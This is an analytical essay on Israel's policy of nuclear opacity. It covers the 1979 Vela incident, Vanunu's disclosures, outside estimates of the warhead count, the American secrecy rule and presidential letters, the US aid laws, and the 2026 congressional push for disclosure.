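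Doing without tests becomes harder as weapon designs become more ambitious. In a boosted weapon, a few grams of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, fuse inside the exploding plutonium and increase the yield. In a thermonuclear weapon, one nuclear explosion sets off a second, much larger stage. *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel's Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020* (Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin, 2021) describes Israeli work on both kinds after the 1973 war, and on small battlefield weapons, including artillery shells. A designer who cannot test such a weapon has to make it heavier and more conservative than necessary, or accept doubt about whether it works.

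The political cost of a test would have been far greater. Israel would have broken the understanding with Nixon and made its arsenal impossible to ignore. From 1977 American law also threatened sanctions against countries outside the recognised five that set off a nuclear device. And Israel had joined the 1963 treaty that bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, so a test in the open air would have made it a treaty violator. (Israel has signed the later treaty against all nuclear tests but not ratified it, as the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which tracks governments' disarmament policies, urges it to do.)

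### The flash of 22 September 1979

Just before one in the morning, Greenwich time, on 22 September 1979, the American satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash of light somewhere over the South Atlantic or southern Indian Ocean. The United States had built the Vela satellites to detect secret nuclear tests by their double flash.

Wright and De Geer, in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, explain why a nuclear explosion produces a double flash. The fireball shines as soon as it forms, but within milliseconds the shock wave around it turns opaque and hides the hot interior, dimming the light. As the shock wave expands and cools, it becomes transparent again and the light returns. The second pulse lasts about a hundred times as long as the first and carries 99 per cent of the energy. Natural processes might match the brightness or the timing, but not both. In the 1979 incident, the light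 dipped after 5 milliseconds and peaked again after 53, a pattern that fits a small bomb.

A panel of scientists working for the CIA found in October that the signals were consistent with a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist and one of the government's most trusted advisers, wrote that he would bet two to one that they came from a nuclear explosion. The White House then appointed its own panel of eight scientists, including Garwin, led by Jack Ruina of MIT. That panel concluded in 1980 that the signals were probably not from a nuclear explosion.

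The panel's main objection concerned the satellite's two light sensors, one more sensitive than the other. When both watch the same distant explosion, their readings should keep a fixed relation, so that each time the first shows 20, for example, the second shows 10. The sensors kept this relation during the first pulse but not the second, as though the light came from something close to the satellite. The panel suggested that a small meteoroid had hit Vela 6911 and knocked off debris that reflected sunlight. It pointed out that the Vela satellites had recorded about a hundred other unexplained signals over the years. Vela 6911 was also more than two years past its design life, and American aircraft had found no fallout. The panel said that it could not calculate the odds and was giving its "collective judgment".

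Wright and De Geer think the panel was wrong about the sensors. The same drift appears in the satellite's record of a French test in 1974, although it starts later there, after about 100 milliseconds. The panel compared the 1979 signal with twelve known explosions, but it had cut those records off where such drift usually begins, so the comparison could not have revealed it. Wright and De Geer also doubt that a meteoroid caused the signal, because solar panels covered most of the satellite and debris from a hit on them would mostly have flown out of the sensors' view. They attribute the early drift in 1979 to the satellite's age and note that it appeared again in later equipment checks. This is reasonable, though one would also expect false signals from an old satellite.

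Other evidence came from underwater sound recorded that day, which the US Naval Research Laboratory analysed and traced to the area of the Prince Edward Islands, a South African possession near the Antarctic. Jack Varona, a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency, said the signals were "unique to nuclear shots in a maritime environment" and called the White House report a "whitewash, due to political considerations". The laboratory's report was still secret when Burr and Cohen wrote in 2016, so outsiders have had to rely on others' descriptions of it.

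The evidence from fallout is weaker. New Zealand scientists mistakenly thought they had found some in rainwater. In *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (2018), a companion to the earlier article, De Geer and Wright examine iodine-131 found in the thyroids of some Australian sheep. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so the sheep must have taken it in recently, and De Geer and Wright argue that the sheep could have grazed under the fallout from a small test. They conclude only that a nuclear test is a "plausible explanation".

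The case against Israel rests on motive, elimination and hearsay, because none of this physical evidence identifies a country. Burr and Cohen report that American nuclear intelligence specialists thought South Africa, the first suspect, lacked the skill to produce so small an explosion. Israel was developing the kinds of weapon for which a test would have been most useful. Raviv later said that an Israeli member of parliament had confirmed his story. Ruina heard something similar from an Israeli visitor at MIT, apparently a former head of the Jericho missile programme, and passed it on to officials, who dismissed it. In February 1980 President Jimmy Carter wrote in his diary of "a growing belief among our scientists" that Israel had carried out a test.

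Burr and Cohen believe the flash detected by a Vela satellite in 1979 was a nuclear test, most likely an Israeli one, but they say the debate is still open and concede that there is little hard evidence of nuclear weapons cooperation between Israel and South Africa. The evidence now looks stronger for an explosion than for a meteoroid. Israel was probably responsible, but the evidence for that depends much more on what people said to one another than the evidence for an explosion does.

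Carter did not want to establish whether the flash was an Israeli nuclear test. The peace treaty between Israel and Egypt, his greatest diplomatic success, was six months old, and a finding that Israel had tested a bomb would have forced him to consider sanctions. A senior State Department official told Leonard Weiss, a Senate adviser on proliferation, that continuing to call the event a nuclear test would ruin his reputation. If the flash was an Israeli bomb, Israel broke both the 1963 treaty and its understanding with Nixon, but kept its opacity because nobody could prove it had tested and Washington preferred not to seek proof.

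### When Israelis talk

Mordechai Vanunu did far more damage to Israel's secrecy than the flash did. He worked as a technician at Dimona from November 1976 to October 1985, partly in the underground plutonium separation plant that American visitors had failed to find in the 1960s. On two nights in September 1985 he secretly took about sixty photographs, including some of a control room and of mock-up bomb parts. He left Israel in January 1986 and gave his notes and photographs to the *Sunday Times* in London.

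The newspaper published them on 5 October 1986. By then an Israeli agent had lured Vanunu to Rome, where her colleagues kidnapped him and shipped him to Israel. A court tried him in secret and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. He had described each stage of plutonium processing, with flow rates, and the production of tritium, which pointed to advanced weapons. According to Burr and Cohen, even American intelligence experts apparently learned from his account.

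Opacity survived the Vanunu affair even though the government all but confirmed that his secrets were genuine by kidnapping and imprisoning him for revealing them. The government never said what the secrets were, and because his trial was closed, it did not have to. Vanunu was also a junior employee, so foreign governments could treat his photographs as evidence without treating them as an Israeli statement. His punishment also deterred others. Kristensen and Korda (2022), who estimate nuclear arsenals professionally, say that people with inside knowledge of the Israeli programme have since been reluctant to speak on the record.

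Ehud Olmert's slip in December 2006 was the opposite case, because he was prime minister but revealed nothing new. He complained in an interview with German television that Iran aspired to nuclear weapons, and said it could not be compared with America, France, Russia or Israel. The natural reading was that Israel had such weapons too. His office denied that he had meant this, saying that he had been listing responsible countries and that Israel would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the region. Some Israeli politicians called for his resignation. Washington did not challenge the retraction, though few people can have believed it.

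In November 2023, a month into the war in Gaza, a radio interviewer asked Amichai Eliyahu, the heritage minister, whether Israel should drop a nuclear bomb on the territory. Eliyahu replied that this was one of the options. Netanyahu suspended him from cabinet meetings, called his words detached from reality, and said that Israel followed international law and avoided harming the innocent. Eliyahu, who belonged to a far-right party and had no part in running the war, said he had been speaking metaphorically. Arab governments and Iran treated the remark as both a threat and an admission that Israel had nuclear weapons. Netanyahu had disowned the use of a nuclear weapon without denying that Israel had one.

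The two wars with Iran in 2025 and 2026 drew more attention to Israel's own weapons, and officials now hint at them a little more freely. Netanyahu made his "textile factory" joke in a prepared speech in July 2026, while he was prime minister, so it was almost certainly deliberate. Some Israeli strategists want to go further. The BESA Center has called for prompt, gradual steps from "deliberate nuclear ambiguity" to "selective nuclear disclosure". But a joke doesn't oblige other governments to respond, and Israel has still not confirmed the arsenal.

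### How outsiders count the warheads

Hans Kristensen and Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists put Israel's arsenal at about 90 warheads in their latest estimate, the same as in 2021. They published it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 10 November 2026. According to Israel National News, they used satellite pictures, leaked and declassified documents, estimates of plutonium production, and a study of the aircraft, missiles and submarines that might carry nuclear weapons.

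Plutonium sets the upper limit. A reactor that runs on uranium makes plutonium at a fairly predictable rate, roughly one gram for each megawatt of heat sustained for a day. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin assume that Dimona started at 39 megawatts and ran for the equivalent of 270 full days a year, which gives about 10 kilograms a year. For later years they could use Vanunu's notes. He had recorded how fast liquid flowed through one unit of the separation plant and how much plutonium each litre contained. Multiplied over the 242 days a year that the plant operated, his figures come to about 21 kilograms. Allowing for interruptions, they reconstructed the reactor's history like this:

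| Period | Assumed power | Plutonium per year | Total for the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964–1970 | 39 megawatts | 10 kg | 70 kg |
| 1971–1976 | 71 megawatts | 20 kg | 120 kg |
| 1977–1986 | 86 megawatts | 20 kg | 200 kg |
| 1987–2020 | 86 megawatts | 20 kg | 680 kg |

The total of 1,070 kilograms is a maximum. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin think Israel probably cut production at some point after 1986, once it had all the plutonium it needed. If it halved output from 1997, the total would be 830 kilograms, which is their estimate, give or take 100. At about 5 kilograms each, this would be enough for 150 to 190 warheads.

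Much of this rests on one witness, Vanunu, and some guesswork. Nobody outside Israel has information about the reactor's operation after he left. Satellite pictures from 1971 and 2021 show the same cooling towers, so the assumed doubling of the reactor's power depends on improvements that outsiders cannot see. Vanunu's notes contradict one another. He also counted the lumps of plutonium that the plant produced each week, which add up to 40 kilograms a year, the figure the *Sunday Times* printed. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin suspect that some of the lumps were old plutonium that Israel was recycling into new weapons.

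The number of warheads depends just as much on how much plutonium each one uses. RECNA, a nuclear disarmament research centre at Nagasaki University, calculates from one estimate of Israel's plutonium stock that it could make 180 to 270 warheads at 4 to 6 kilograms each, or 262 to 515 if Israeli designers need only 2 to 4 kilograms. Vanunu's figure was about 4.4 kilograms, according to the Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks weapons proliferation.

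None of these calculations gives the number of warheads that Israel has built. Kristensen and Knight-Boyle cite a stock of 800 to 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, enough for 160 to 250 weapons, but assume that Israel holds some of it in reserve and has no reason to build warheads it cannot deliver. They estimate that it has up to 50 Jericho missiles, plus aircraft and perhaps submarine-launched cruise missiles. Basing the estimate on delivery systems is sensible, but it requires guessing which aircraft and submarines have a nuclear role.

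Other people have given much higher figures. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) lists a Russian estimate of 130 to 200, Colin Powell's figure of 200, and claims that Israel had about 400 by the late 1990s. Powell, a former secretary of state, presumably had some knowledge of the arsenal, but he mentioned the number in passing in a private email that hackers later leaked. Many of the estimates near 90 come from the same few people, so they are less of a consensus than they appear. Kristensen also co-wrote the chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) that gives 90. The Los Angeles Times' *Israel has 80 nuclear warheads, can make 115 to 190 more* (2013) reported a count of 80 that he also co-wrote. The public evidence doesn't support much more precision than a range of 80 to 200.

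Israel may be preparing to replace the reactor that makes its plutonium. Satellite images since 2021 have shown the largest building project at Dimona in decades, including an excavation several storeys deep and access tunnels near the reactor. Images from 2026 show a new circular structure about as wide as the existing reactor. Kristensen and Knight-Boyle stress that nothing yet proves the structure is a reactor, and suggest that the work may be meant to keep the old one running. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in the SIPRI chapter *World nuclear forces*, think a new reactor is possible.

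Either would make sense even if Israel wanted no more warheads. Tritium decays by about 5.5 per cent a year, so a hundred boosted weapons containing about 10 grams each need about 55 grams of new tritium a year. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin calculate that Dimona can make about that much, and suspect that this has been its main purpose for decades.

### Can an unacknowledged weapon deter?

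It suited Israel to argue, as Rabin did in 1968, that a hidden bomb does not deter. But an unstated threat does seem weak, and two wars offer some evidence of how weak it is.

Israel's bomb did not deter Egypt and Syria from attacking Israeli forces in Sinai and on the Golan Heights on 6 October 1973, although their leaders had good reason to suspect that it existed. Defenders of the policy argue that the bomb limited the war, because both armies fought for territory that Israel had taken in 1967 and did not try to destroy the country. That is possible, but Egypt planned to advance only a few miles beyond the Suez Canal because its anti-aircraft missiles could not protect its troops much farther. On the second day, according to Arnan Azaryahu, an aide to one of the ministers present, Defence Minister Moshe Dayan asked for permission to prepare a nuclear demonstration, and Prime Minister Golda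 Meir refused. The government preferred to keep the weapon out of sight even when its army was in trouble.

In 1991 Iraq fired about forty Scud missiles at Israel. All carried conventional explosives, although Iraq also had chemical warheads. Saddam Hussein had talked privately for years about Israel's bomb as a fact, so he did not need an Israeli announcement to fear it. But the United States had also warned Iraq against using chemical weapons, and had half a million troops nearby to back up the warning. The chemical warheads also may not have worked well. The Israeli bomb probably contributed to Saddam's restraint, but nobody can say how much.

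In both wars the enemy attacked with conventional weapons and held back from anything worse, or had nothing worse to use. Iran's missile attacks on Israel since 2024 follow the same pattern. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Israel's Nuclear Deterrence* concludes that an opaque arsenal becomes relevant only once conventional deterrence has failed completely. But opacity probably doesn't cause this limitation. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 although Britain had openly possessed nuclear weapons for thirty years, and India and Pakistan, which both declare theirs, fought each other in May 2025. Nuclear weapons seem to protect poorly against limited attacks, whether or not their owner declares them.

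Deterrence depends on the enemy believing that the weapons exist and might be used. Kristensen and Norris (2014), in *Israel’s Nuclear Weapons, 2014*, observe that "friend and foe alike" accept that Israel is nuclear-armed, so an announcement would add little to the belief that the weapons exist. But silence about when Israel might use them carries a risk, because an enemy that has never been told Israel's red lines might cross one by mistake. This is the best argument for the selective disclosure that the BESA Center wants.

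### The democratic objection

The historian Avner Cohen is also the best-known Israeli critic of opacity. He published *Israel and the Bomb* in the United States in 1998 without the censor's approval. The Israeli authorities questioned him at length when he came back in 2001 but did not charge him. In *The Worst-Kept Secret* (2010), he accepts that Israel had good reasons for building the bomb and that opacity once served it well, but argues that opacity has harmed Israeli democracy.

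Because Israel's government will not admit to having nuclear weapons, its citizens cannot debate them, vote on how many to build, or ask who may order their use. Cohen argues that the people who run the programme have in effect escaped normal public control, and that the taboo has lasted so long that most Israelis no longer notice it and censor themselves. He would like Israel to acknowledge the arsenal in some careful form and put the nuclear establishment under proper legislation. Other democracies keep warhead designs and targets secret but still debate the weapons publicly. The British parliament, for example, voted in 2016 to replace the submarines that carry Britain's missiles.

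Israeli defenders of the policy reply that elected leaders do control the arsenal. The atomic energy commission answers to the prime minister, and a few members of the Knesset receive secret briefings. Polls have long shown that most Israelis support opacity, so the public has arguably consented to the secrecy. Defenders also think that an announcement would put pressure on Arab governments to respond, bring demands for inspection and disarmament, and strain Washington's tolerance of the arsenal. Few Israelis would accept those risks for the sake of a better public debate.

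The defenders of secrecy are probably right about what most Israelis want. But the briefings given to a handful of legislators depend on the goodwill of officials, and legislators who disagree can do little because they may not tell anyone what they heard. Accepting secrecy in general is also different from agreeing to particular decisions, and Israel is making a large one at Dimona. Its officials have talked of running the reactor there, which started up in the early 1960s, until 2040. Uzi Even, a former Dimona scientist and member of the atomic energy commission, wants it closed, according to *One of the world's oldest nuclear plants*. The reactor's defenders answer that it supplies tritium and reminds enemies that Israel will fight. The government has not told the people who live nearby what it is building at the site, and most of what they know about the new round structure comes from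 two researchers in the United States.

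## How does the United States keep its side, and should the silence end?

The American half of the 1969 understanding binds only the government. Presidents and diplomats avoid discussing Israel's nuclear weapons, officials with security clearances can lose their jobs for discussing them, and several presidents have reportedly given Israel written promises about its deterrent. The United States has no censor like the one that stops Israeli journalists from stating that their country has nuclear weapons, and American newspapers, professors and retired officials write about the arsenal as they like.

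### What officials may say

In 1975 a congressman asked the State Department what it knew about the Israeli programme. American intelligence agencies had concluded in a secret estimate the year before that Israel had already produced nuclear weapons. A memorandum of 15 October 1975, published by the National Security Archive, shows State Department officials debating whether to tell him so. They preferred a far more equivocal answer because a plain one, if leaked, "would have the effect of fact" and cause political trouble in the Middle East and among allies. Kissinger, who in 1969 had wanted to keep Israel's bomb from becoming an established fact, was by then secretary of state. This is the best-documented part of the American silence, since the officials wrote down their reasons.

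The CIA accidentally revealed the secret a few years later, when it released a summary of the 1974 estimate to an environmental group. John Despres, the officer responsible for censoring the summary, told the Center for Public Integrity that colleagues had misread his instructions and swapped the parts to release with the parts to withhold (*The 47-year-old nuclear elephant in the room*, 2014). The story made headlines, but officials still would not confirm that Israel had nuclear weapons. A former State Department official from the Bush years said that officials would say "we assume" or "it's reported" that Israel had them, but would never state it as fact. At his first White House press conference, in 2009, Barack Obama said he did not want to speculate about which Middle Eastern countries had nuclear weapons.

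The silence has extended even to secret papers. A former intelligence official told the Center for Public Integrity that in the 1990s he read a highly classified survey meant to cover every foreign nuclear weapons programme and found no mention of Israel. He complained and eventually got a short mention added.

The Energy Department, which runs the American weapons laboratories, backs this habit with a rule, a classification bulletin called WNP-136 that tells employees how to treat the subject. *Challenging the secret "Israel Nuclear Weapons Gag Order" WNP-136*, from IRmep, a research and advocacy group critical of American policy towards Israel, dates the bulletin to 6 September 2012 and says that it forbids comment even on information already in the public domain. Outsiders cannot fully check this because the department has released only a redacted copy, but the title on that copy refers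 to "the Potential for an Israeli Nuclear Capability", so its subject is clear. The bulletin probably put an older practice into writing, since *Israel has nukes. It’s time to admit it* (Burr, Lawless and Sokolski, 2024) traces the ban to a White House regulation from the period of the original understanding.

James Doyle, an analyst at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, seems to have been punished under the rule. In February 2013 he published an article in the journal *Survival* that criticised nuclear deterrence and remarked that nuclear weapons had not deterred Egypt and Syria from attacking Israel in 1973. Three secrecy specialists at the laboratory found nothing classified in the article. Senior officials overruled them, declared the published article secret, docked his pay and searched his home computer. The laboratory dismissed him in the summer of 2014 but said the dismissal had nothing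 to do with what he wrote. Nobody told Doyle which sentence was the problem, but the department cited the bulletin when it rejected his appeal, and his remark about Israel was his only reference to a sensitive foreign programme. The Federation of American Scientists complained that two reviewers should not be able to reach opposite conclusions about the same manuscript, and the head of the government's nuclear weapons agency promised to review the guidance.

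More senior people have said far more without being punished. Robert Gates, then a university president, listed Israel among the nuclear powers around Iran at his 2006 Senate confirmation hearing for secretary of defense. Jimmy Carter, long out of office, put the arsenal at 150 warheads or more. Gary Samore, Obama's chief adviser on non-proliferation until 2013, said that the existence of Israel's weapons didn't sound very classified to him. The government evidently enforces the rule most strictly against middle-ranking employees, who have clearances to lose and no political standing. The rule also covers old material. The Pentagon made Richard Lawless, a former CIA officer, cut references to the Israeli programme from a book that the CIA's own reviewers had approved. According to Burr and colleagues, the Pentagon also blacked out every mention of the programme in a diplomatic memorandum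 about sixty years old.

### The presidential letters

The letters are harder to document. Adam Entous (2018) reported in the *New Yorker* article *How Trump and Three Other U.S. Presidents Protected Israel's Worst-Kept Secret* that Bill Clinton, George W. Bush, Barack Obama and Donald Trump had each signed one.

For two decades Israel relied on an unwritten understanding with the United States. After the Gulf War of 1991, the major powers began to discuss a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and Israeli officials decided they needed a written commitment. Clinton signed the first letter as part of the agreement that brought Israel to the Wye River talks with the Palestinians in 1998. He assured Israel that no future American arms control initiative would "detract" from its "deterrent" capabilities. Israeli officials later added language saying that Israel would defend itself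 by itself, meaning that it would not accept American nuclear protection in place of its own weapons.

Obama signed the letter in May 2009, a month after his Prague speech calling for a world without nuclear weapons. When Israeli officials brought the letter to the White House in February 2017, Trump's aides had never heard of it. Previous administrations had sent their copies to the archives, so only the Israelis had the earlier texts. The aides resented the Israelis' urgency, and there was some swearing, but Trump eventually signed.

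The two governments read the letters differently, as they had the word "introduce" in 1968. Israeli leaders treat them as a promise that Washington will not press Israel to give up its weapons while it faces threats to its existence. American officials told Entous that the letters were less explicit than that and not binding. One said that the United States had merely accepted Israel's argument that it would not disarm under current conditions.

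Most of this comes from officials whom Entous did not name, and neither government has published a letter. But he evidently spoke to people on both sides and from several administrations, and Obama said something similar in public. After meeting Netanyahu in July 2010, Obama said the United States would never ask Israel to take steps that undermined its security. The letters therefore very probably exist, but their exact wording, on which the disagreement depends, is unknown. Some accounts also overstate what the letters promise. *IRmep Sues NARA for Secret Clinton and Bush Nuclear Pledges to Israel*, which announced a lawsuit to get the first two released, describes them as promises not to discuss the weapons in public. Entous reported promises about pressure and deterrence, and mentioned no American promise of silence.

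### Would a finding cut off aid?

Two American laws from the 1970s, named after Senators Stuart Symington and John Glenn, are the usual explanation for why presidents cannot acknowledge Israel's widely known nuclear weapons. People on opposite sides of the argument believe that a formal finding that Israel has these weapons would oblige the president to end aid, worth about $3.8 billion a year. Opponents of aid welcome the prospect, and supporters of Israel give it as a reason to keep quiet.

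The texts are narrower than that. The current versions are the U.S. Code sections *Nuclear enrichment transfers* and *Nuclear reprocessing transfers, illegal exports for nuclear explosive devices*. Nothing happens under either section until the president makes a determination.

| Provision | What the president would have to determine | How aid could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Symington amendment | Since 4 August 1977 the country has supplied or received uranium enrichment technology, and the recipient has not put all its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards | The president certifies that a cut-off would seriously harm vital American interests, and that he has reliable assurances that the country will not acquire or develop nuclear weapons |
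| Glenn amendment, on reprocessing | Since 4 August 1977 the country has supplied or received technology for separating plutonium | The president certifies that a cut-off would seriously harm non-proliferation aims or endanger the common defence |
| Glenn amendment, on explosive devices | Since mid-1994 a country other than the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states has received or detonated a nuclear device | The president may delay sanctions for up to 30 days of the congressional session, but can waive them only if Congress passes a joint resolution |
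| Glenn amendment, on designs and components | Since mid-1994 such a country has sought and received important secret design information or components for a device | The president certifies that sanctions would have a serious adverse effect on vital American interests |

The first two provisions stop economic and military aid. The other two go much further and end arms sales, weapons export licences and government credit. They also bar American banks from lending to the country's government, except to buy food.

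None of these provisions applies to a country merely because it has a bomb. A president could announce that Israel has 90 warheads without making any of the determinations in the table. France supplied the technology for Dimona well before the 1977 cutoff. If Israel tested a device in 1979, the current text would not apply, because it covers only detonations since 1994, though Carter faced an earlier version. A remark by a secretary of state would not trigger the sanctions on devices and components either, because the president may not delegate those determinations.

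In the Pressler amendment, Congress made aid to Pakistan depend on whether the country possessed a nuclear explosive device. The Symington and Glenn amendments contain no such condition, which is good evidence that possession alone does not trigger them.

Those who think aid is already illegal rely more on the purpose of the laws. Veterans For Peace (2024), an American anti-war group, told the government that the amendments forbid military aid to any country with nuclear weapons outside the NPT's controls. IRmep (2016) argued in a lawsuit that several agencies had acted together to thwart the law, and that the secrecy rule was part of the effort. *Is US Aid to Israel Legal Under American Nonproliferation Law?* (2026), an article on Military.com, is more cautious. It accepts that nothing happens without a presidential determination, but argues that successive presidents have avoided making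 one to escape the consequences, which leaves Congress's intention unfulfilled. This argument has some merit. The laws set no deadline for a determination, so a president can put one off indefinitely.

But the complaint works only if a president has evidence on which to base a determination, for example that Israel has imported enrichment or plutonium separation technology since 1977, or bomb components since 1994. The public evidence doesn't establish this, although the intelligence agencies may know more. An official admission would make such questions much harder to avoid. It would also make the Symington waiver awkward, because a president could hardly certify that he had reliable assurances that Israel would not acquire nuclear weapons just after saying that it had them.

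Even then, Congress could preserve the aid. The United States imposed the Glenn sanctions on India and Pakistan after their nuclear tests in May 1998, but by October 1999 Congress had given the president broad authority to waive them. The laws that fund aid to Israel often authorise it "notwithstanding any other provision of law", according to *Is US Aid to Israel Legal Under American Nonproliferation Law?*. Such a clause would probably override both amendments.

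So a finding would probably not cut off aid by itself. It might force a vote on an exemption, which Israel would have won easily ten years ago but is less certain to win now. The IMEU Policy Project, which campaigns against arms deliveries to Israel, reports in its memorandum *US and International Law Require Ending All Weapons to Israel* that forty senators voted on 15 April 2026 to block some or all of a delivery of bombs and bulldozers worth nearly $500 million. Trump said in early November that the United States might stop its military aid at the end of the year because Israel no longer needed it, CNN reported. If it does, the argument about aid will lose much of its force, but the Glenn sanctions on arms sales would still matter because Israel flies American aircraft.

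### The challenge of 2026

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 gave members of Congress a practical reason to ask about Israel's arsenal. Iran fired missiles at the area around Dimona, and American forces were fighting alongside a country whose nuclear weapons their government would not discuss. On 25 March Joaquin Castro, a Texas Democrat on the House foreign affairs and intelligence committees, asked Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, what nuclear capabilities Israel had. DiNanno said he could not answer.

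On 4 May Castro and 29 other House Democrats wrote to Marco Rubio. Cirincione reproduces their letter in full in *Time to Stop Pretending Israel Does Not Have Nuclear Weapons*. They asked what weapons and launchers Israel had, whether it enriched uranium, and whether Dimona produced plutonium. They also asked whether Israel had told Washington its red lines, whether it had given any assurance that it would not use nuclear weapons, and what plans the administration had made in case Israel did use them. Their last questions were about what rule had prevented DiNanno from answering, who had issued it and whom it bound. They asked the administration to rescind the rule, and offered to solve through legislation any problems that disclosure created under non-proliferation law, as Congress had done for India.

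The letter's signatories included the two chairs of the congressional working group on nuclear arms control, according to *Democratic Lawmakers Challenge U.S. Policy on Israeli Nuclear Weapons* (Rostampour, 2026). But no Republicans signed, and neither did most Democrats. Avner Cohen still thought the letter broke with a bipartisan norm, and said people had not dared to do this before.

The lawmakers had asked for a reply by 18 May. The State Department answered on 1 June that its longstanding policy, under both parties, was not to comment publicly on "specific platforms and postures". It referred questions about Israel's capabilities to the Israeli government, which does not answer such questions. Castro called the response bizarre.

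Castro put the question to Rubio in person two days later. After his remark about what most of the world believes, Rubio said that Israel had never acknowledged the weapons and that not discussing them was "a feature of our foreign policy". Castro said he was shocked that the government would not try to find out Israel's red lines and tell the committee that oversees it. Rubio called this a fair request and suggested Castro could get a fuller answer in a classified setting. In *Castro Demands Answers from Secretary Rubio on Israel's Nuclear Capabilities*, Castro described this as a commitment to provide more information.

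In late November Castro evidently still didn't have the answer he wanted. He told the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* that the administration's lack of transparency disappointed and worried him, and that he would keep trying in the next Congress with the tools available to the majority, according to Yakın Doğu Haber's *ABD'de bir ilk*, a Turkish report of the interview. Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Committee chairs can then call hearings, subpoena documents and write reporting requirements into bills. Under House rules the intelligence committee can vote to publish classified information, and if the president objects, the full House can decide. But Castro will need the support of chairs and party leaders, and only 30 House Democrats signed his letter.

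### The case for speaking

Castro and his colleagues argue first that Congress cannot judge the dangers of a war if it doesn't know what might lead an ally to use nuclear weapons. They are right that this matters. In January 2024 Henry Sokolski's research centre ran an unclassified war game in which Israel struck Iran twice, using 51 nuclear weapons in all, and Iran replied with one of its own. Afterwards none of the players felt able to say how much of Iran's nuclear programme would survive such strikes, or whether Washington, Moscow or Beijing would join in. Burr and colleagues want American and Israeli officials to study these questions together, and say the secrecy rule prevents it.

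This is a good argument for telling Congress but a weaker one for telling the public. A secret briefing could cover red lines and contingency plans, and Rubio has offered one. Officials could also run their own war games in secret. But the silence has sometimes extended to classified work, as the 1990s survey showed, so members of Congress have reason to doubt that a full secret account exists. The administration may also not know Israel's red lines, and an American announcement would not oblige Israel to reveal them.

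The lawmakers also object to unequal treatment. The United States openly acknowledges the weapons of the other eight nuclear-armed states, including North Korea's, and Castro says that officials readily brief Congress on Russia, China, India and Pakistan. In a 2014 article, Paul Pillar, a former senior intelligence officer for the Middle East, was so wary of the rule that he called Israel's warheads "kumquats". He wrote that the rest of the world sees the American position as both "living a lie" and a double standard.

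Acknowledgement would end the lie but leave most of the double standard in place. The United States would still be arming a nuclear-armed country outside the NPT while bombing another country to keep it from getting the bomb, and would now be doing so openly. CNN notes that candour could therefore damage American credibility further. It could also reopen the scandal over a Pennsylvania uranium plant that American officials discovered in the mid-1960s was missing hundreds of pounds of weapons-grade uranium. Some intelligence officials believed the uranium had gone to Israel.

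The damage to the secrecy system is easier to establish. William Leonard, who oversaw classification across the government under George W. Bush, said that protecting a known secret undermines the system's integrity. Steven Aftergood, then the Federation of American Scientists' specialist on secrecy, added that managers can use a rule protecting a known secret to punish people for something else, as Doyle believed they had done to him. These harms are real, and the rule doesn't protect anything that Iran or Egypt doesn't already know.

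### The case for silence

The main argument for silence is that an Israeli announcement might increase pressure on other countries in the region to follow, as Matthew Kroenig, a nuclear strategist at Georgetown University, told CNN. Samore has said much the same about Arab states and Iran. The collapse of the Soviet Union removed the basis for Kissinger's fear of a Soviet response, but it didn't affect Kroenig's argument.

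The case for silence depends on Arab governments responding to an official statement about weapons they already believe Israel has. There is little sign of this so far. The CIA's accidental release, Gates's testimony and Olmert's slip all made news, but no Arab government is known to have begun a weapons programme because of them. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2023 that his country would have to get a bomb if Iran did. He did not mention an Israeli announcement, though he has good reason not to, since he wants a nuclear agreement with Washington. The silence has not removed the temptation either, as American intelligence believes that Saudi Arabia has not ruled out nuclear weapons, according to Israel National News' *US intelligence* (2026).

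Still, a formal declaration would be the first disclosure that could not be denied. Arab leaders can now tell their publics that nothing is certain, but after an announcement they might find it embarrassing to do nothing. Kroenig and Samore were also talking about a declaration by Israel, whereas Castro wants the United States to speak. An American statement would be less provocative, particularly if it answered a congressman's question. Kroenig's fear is plausible, but he offers no example of it coming true, and nobody can test it without taking the risk.

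A reader who commented on Cirincione's essay worried that far-right ministers might feel free to threaten people with nuclear weapons if Israel acknowledged having them. Under opacity, the prime minister has a reason to disown a politician who talks loosely about the weapons, as Netanyahu did with Amichai Eliyahu in 2023. Other nuclear-armed governments control what their ministers say, but some of them also make nuclear threats.

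### Saying a little more

Several proposals stop short of a full declaration. In 2010 Avner Cohen and Marvin Miller argued in the journal *Foreign Affairs* that Israel should reconsider opacity, because foreign support for its military superiority depended on Israel also keeping a moral advantage. Cohen favours a careful acknowledgement that would reveal no numbers, designs or plans. After the news about the presidential letters, Haaretz's *Time for Israel to Drop Nuclear Ambiguity* also called for a change, and described the letters as a ritual in which each new president renews America's approval.

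Cohen and Miller assume that acknowledging its weapons would earn Israel some credit as a responsible nuclear power. India's experience gives this some support, since India declared its weapons in 1998 and within ten years had a civil nuclear agreement with the United States. But India was a huge market and a useful counterweight to China, and American officials were eager for its friendship. Israel already has most of what it wants from Washington, and after the war in Gaza few other governments are inclined to reward it.

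They also need a partial acknowledgement to stay partial. Britain and France manage this, but Israel would face the demands for inspection and disarmament that defenders of opacity fear. It could refuse them, as it does now, but it would be doing so as a declared nuclear power. Most Israeli officials clearly think that would be much worse than the present position, though this is a matter of judgement.

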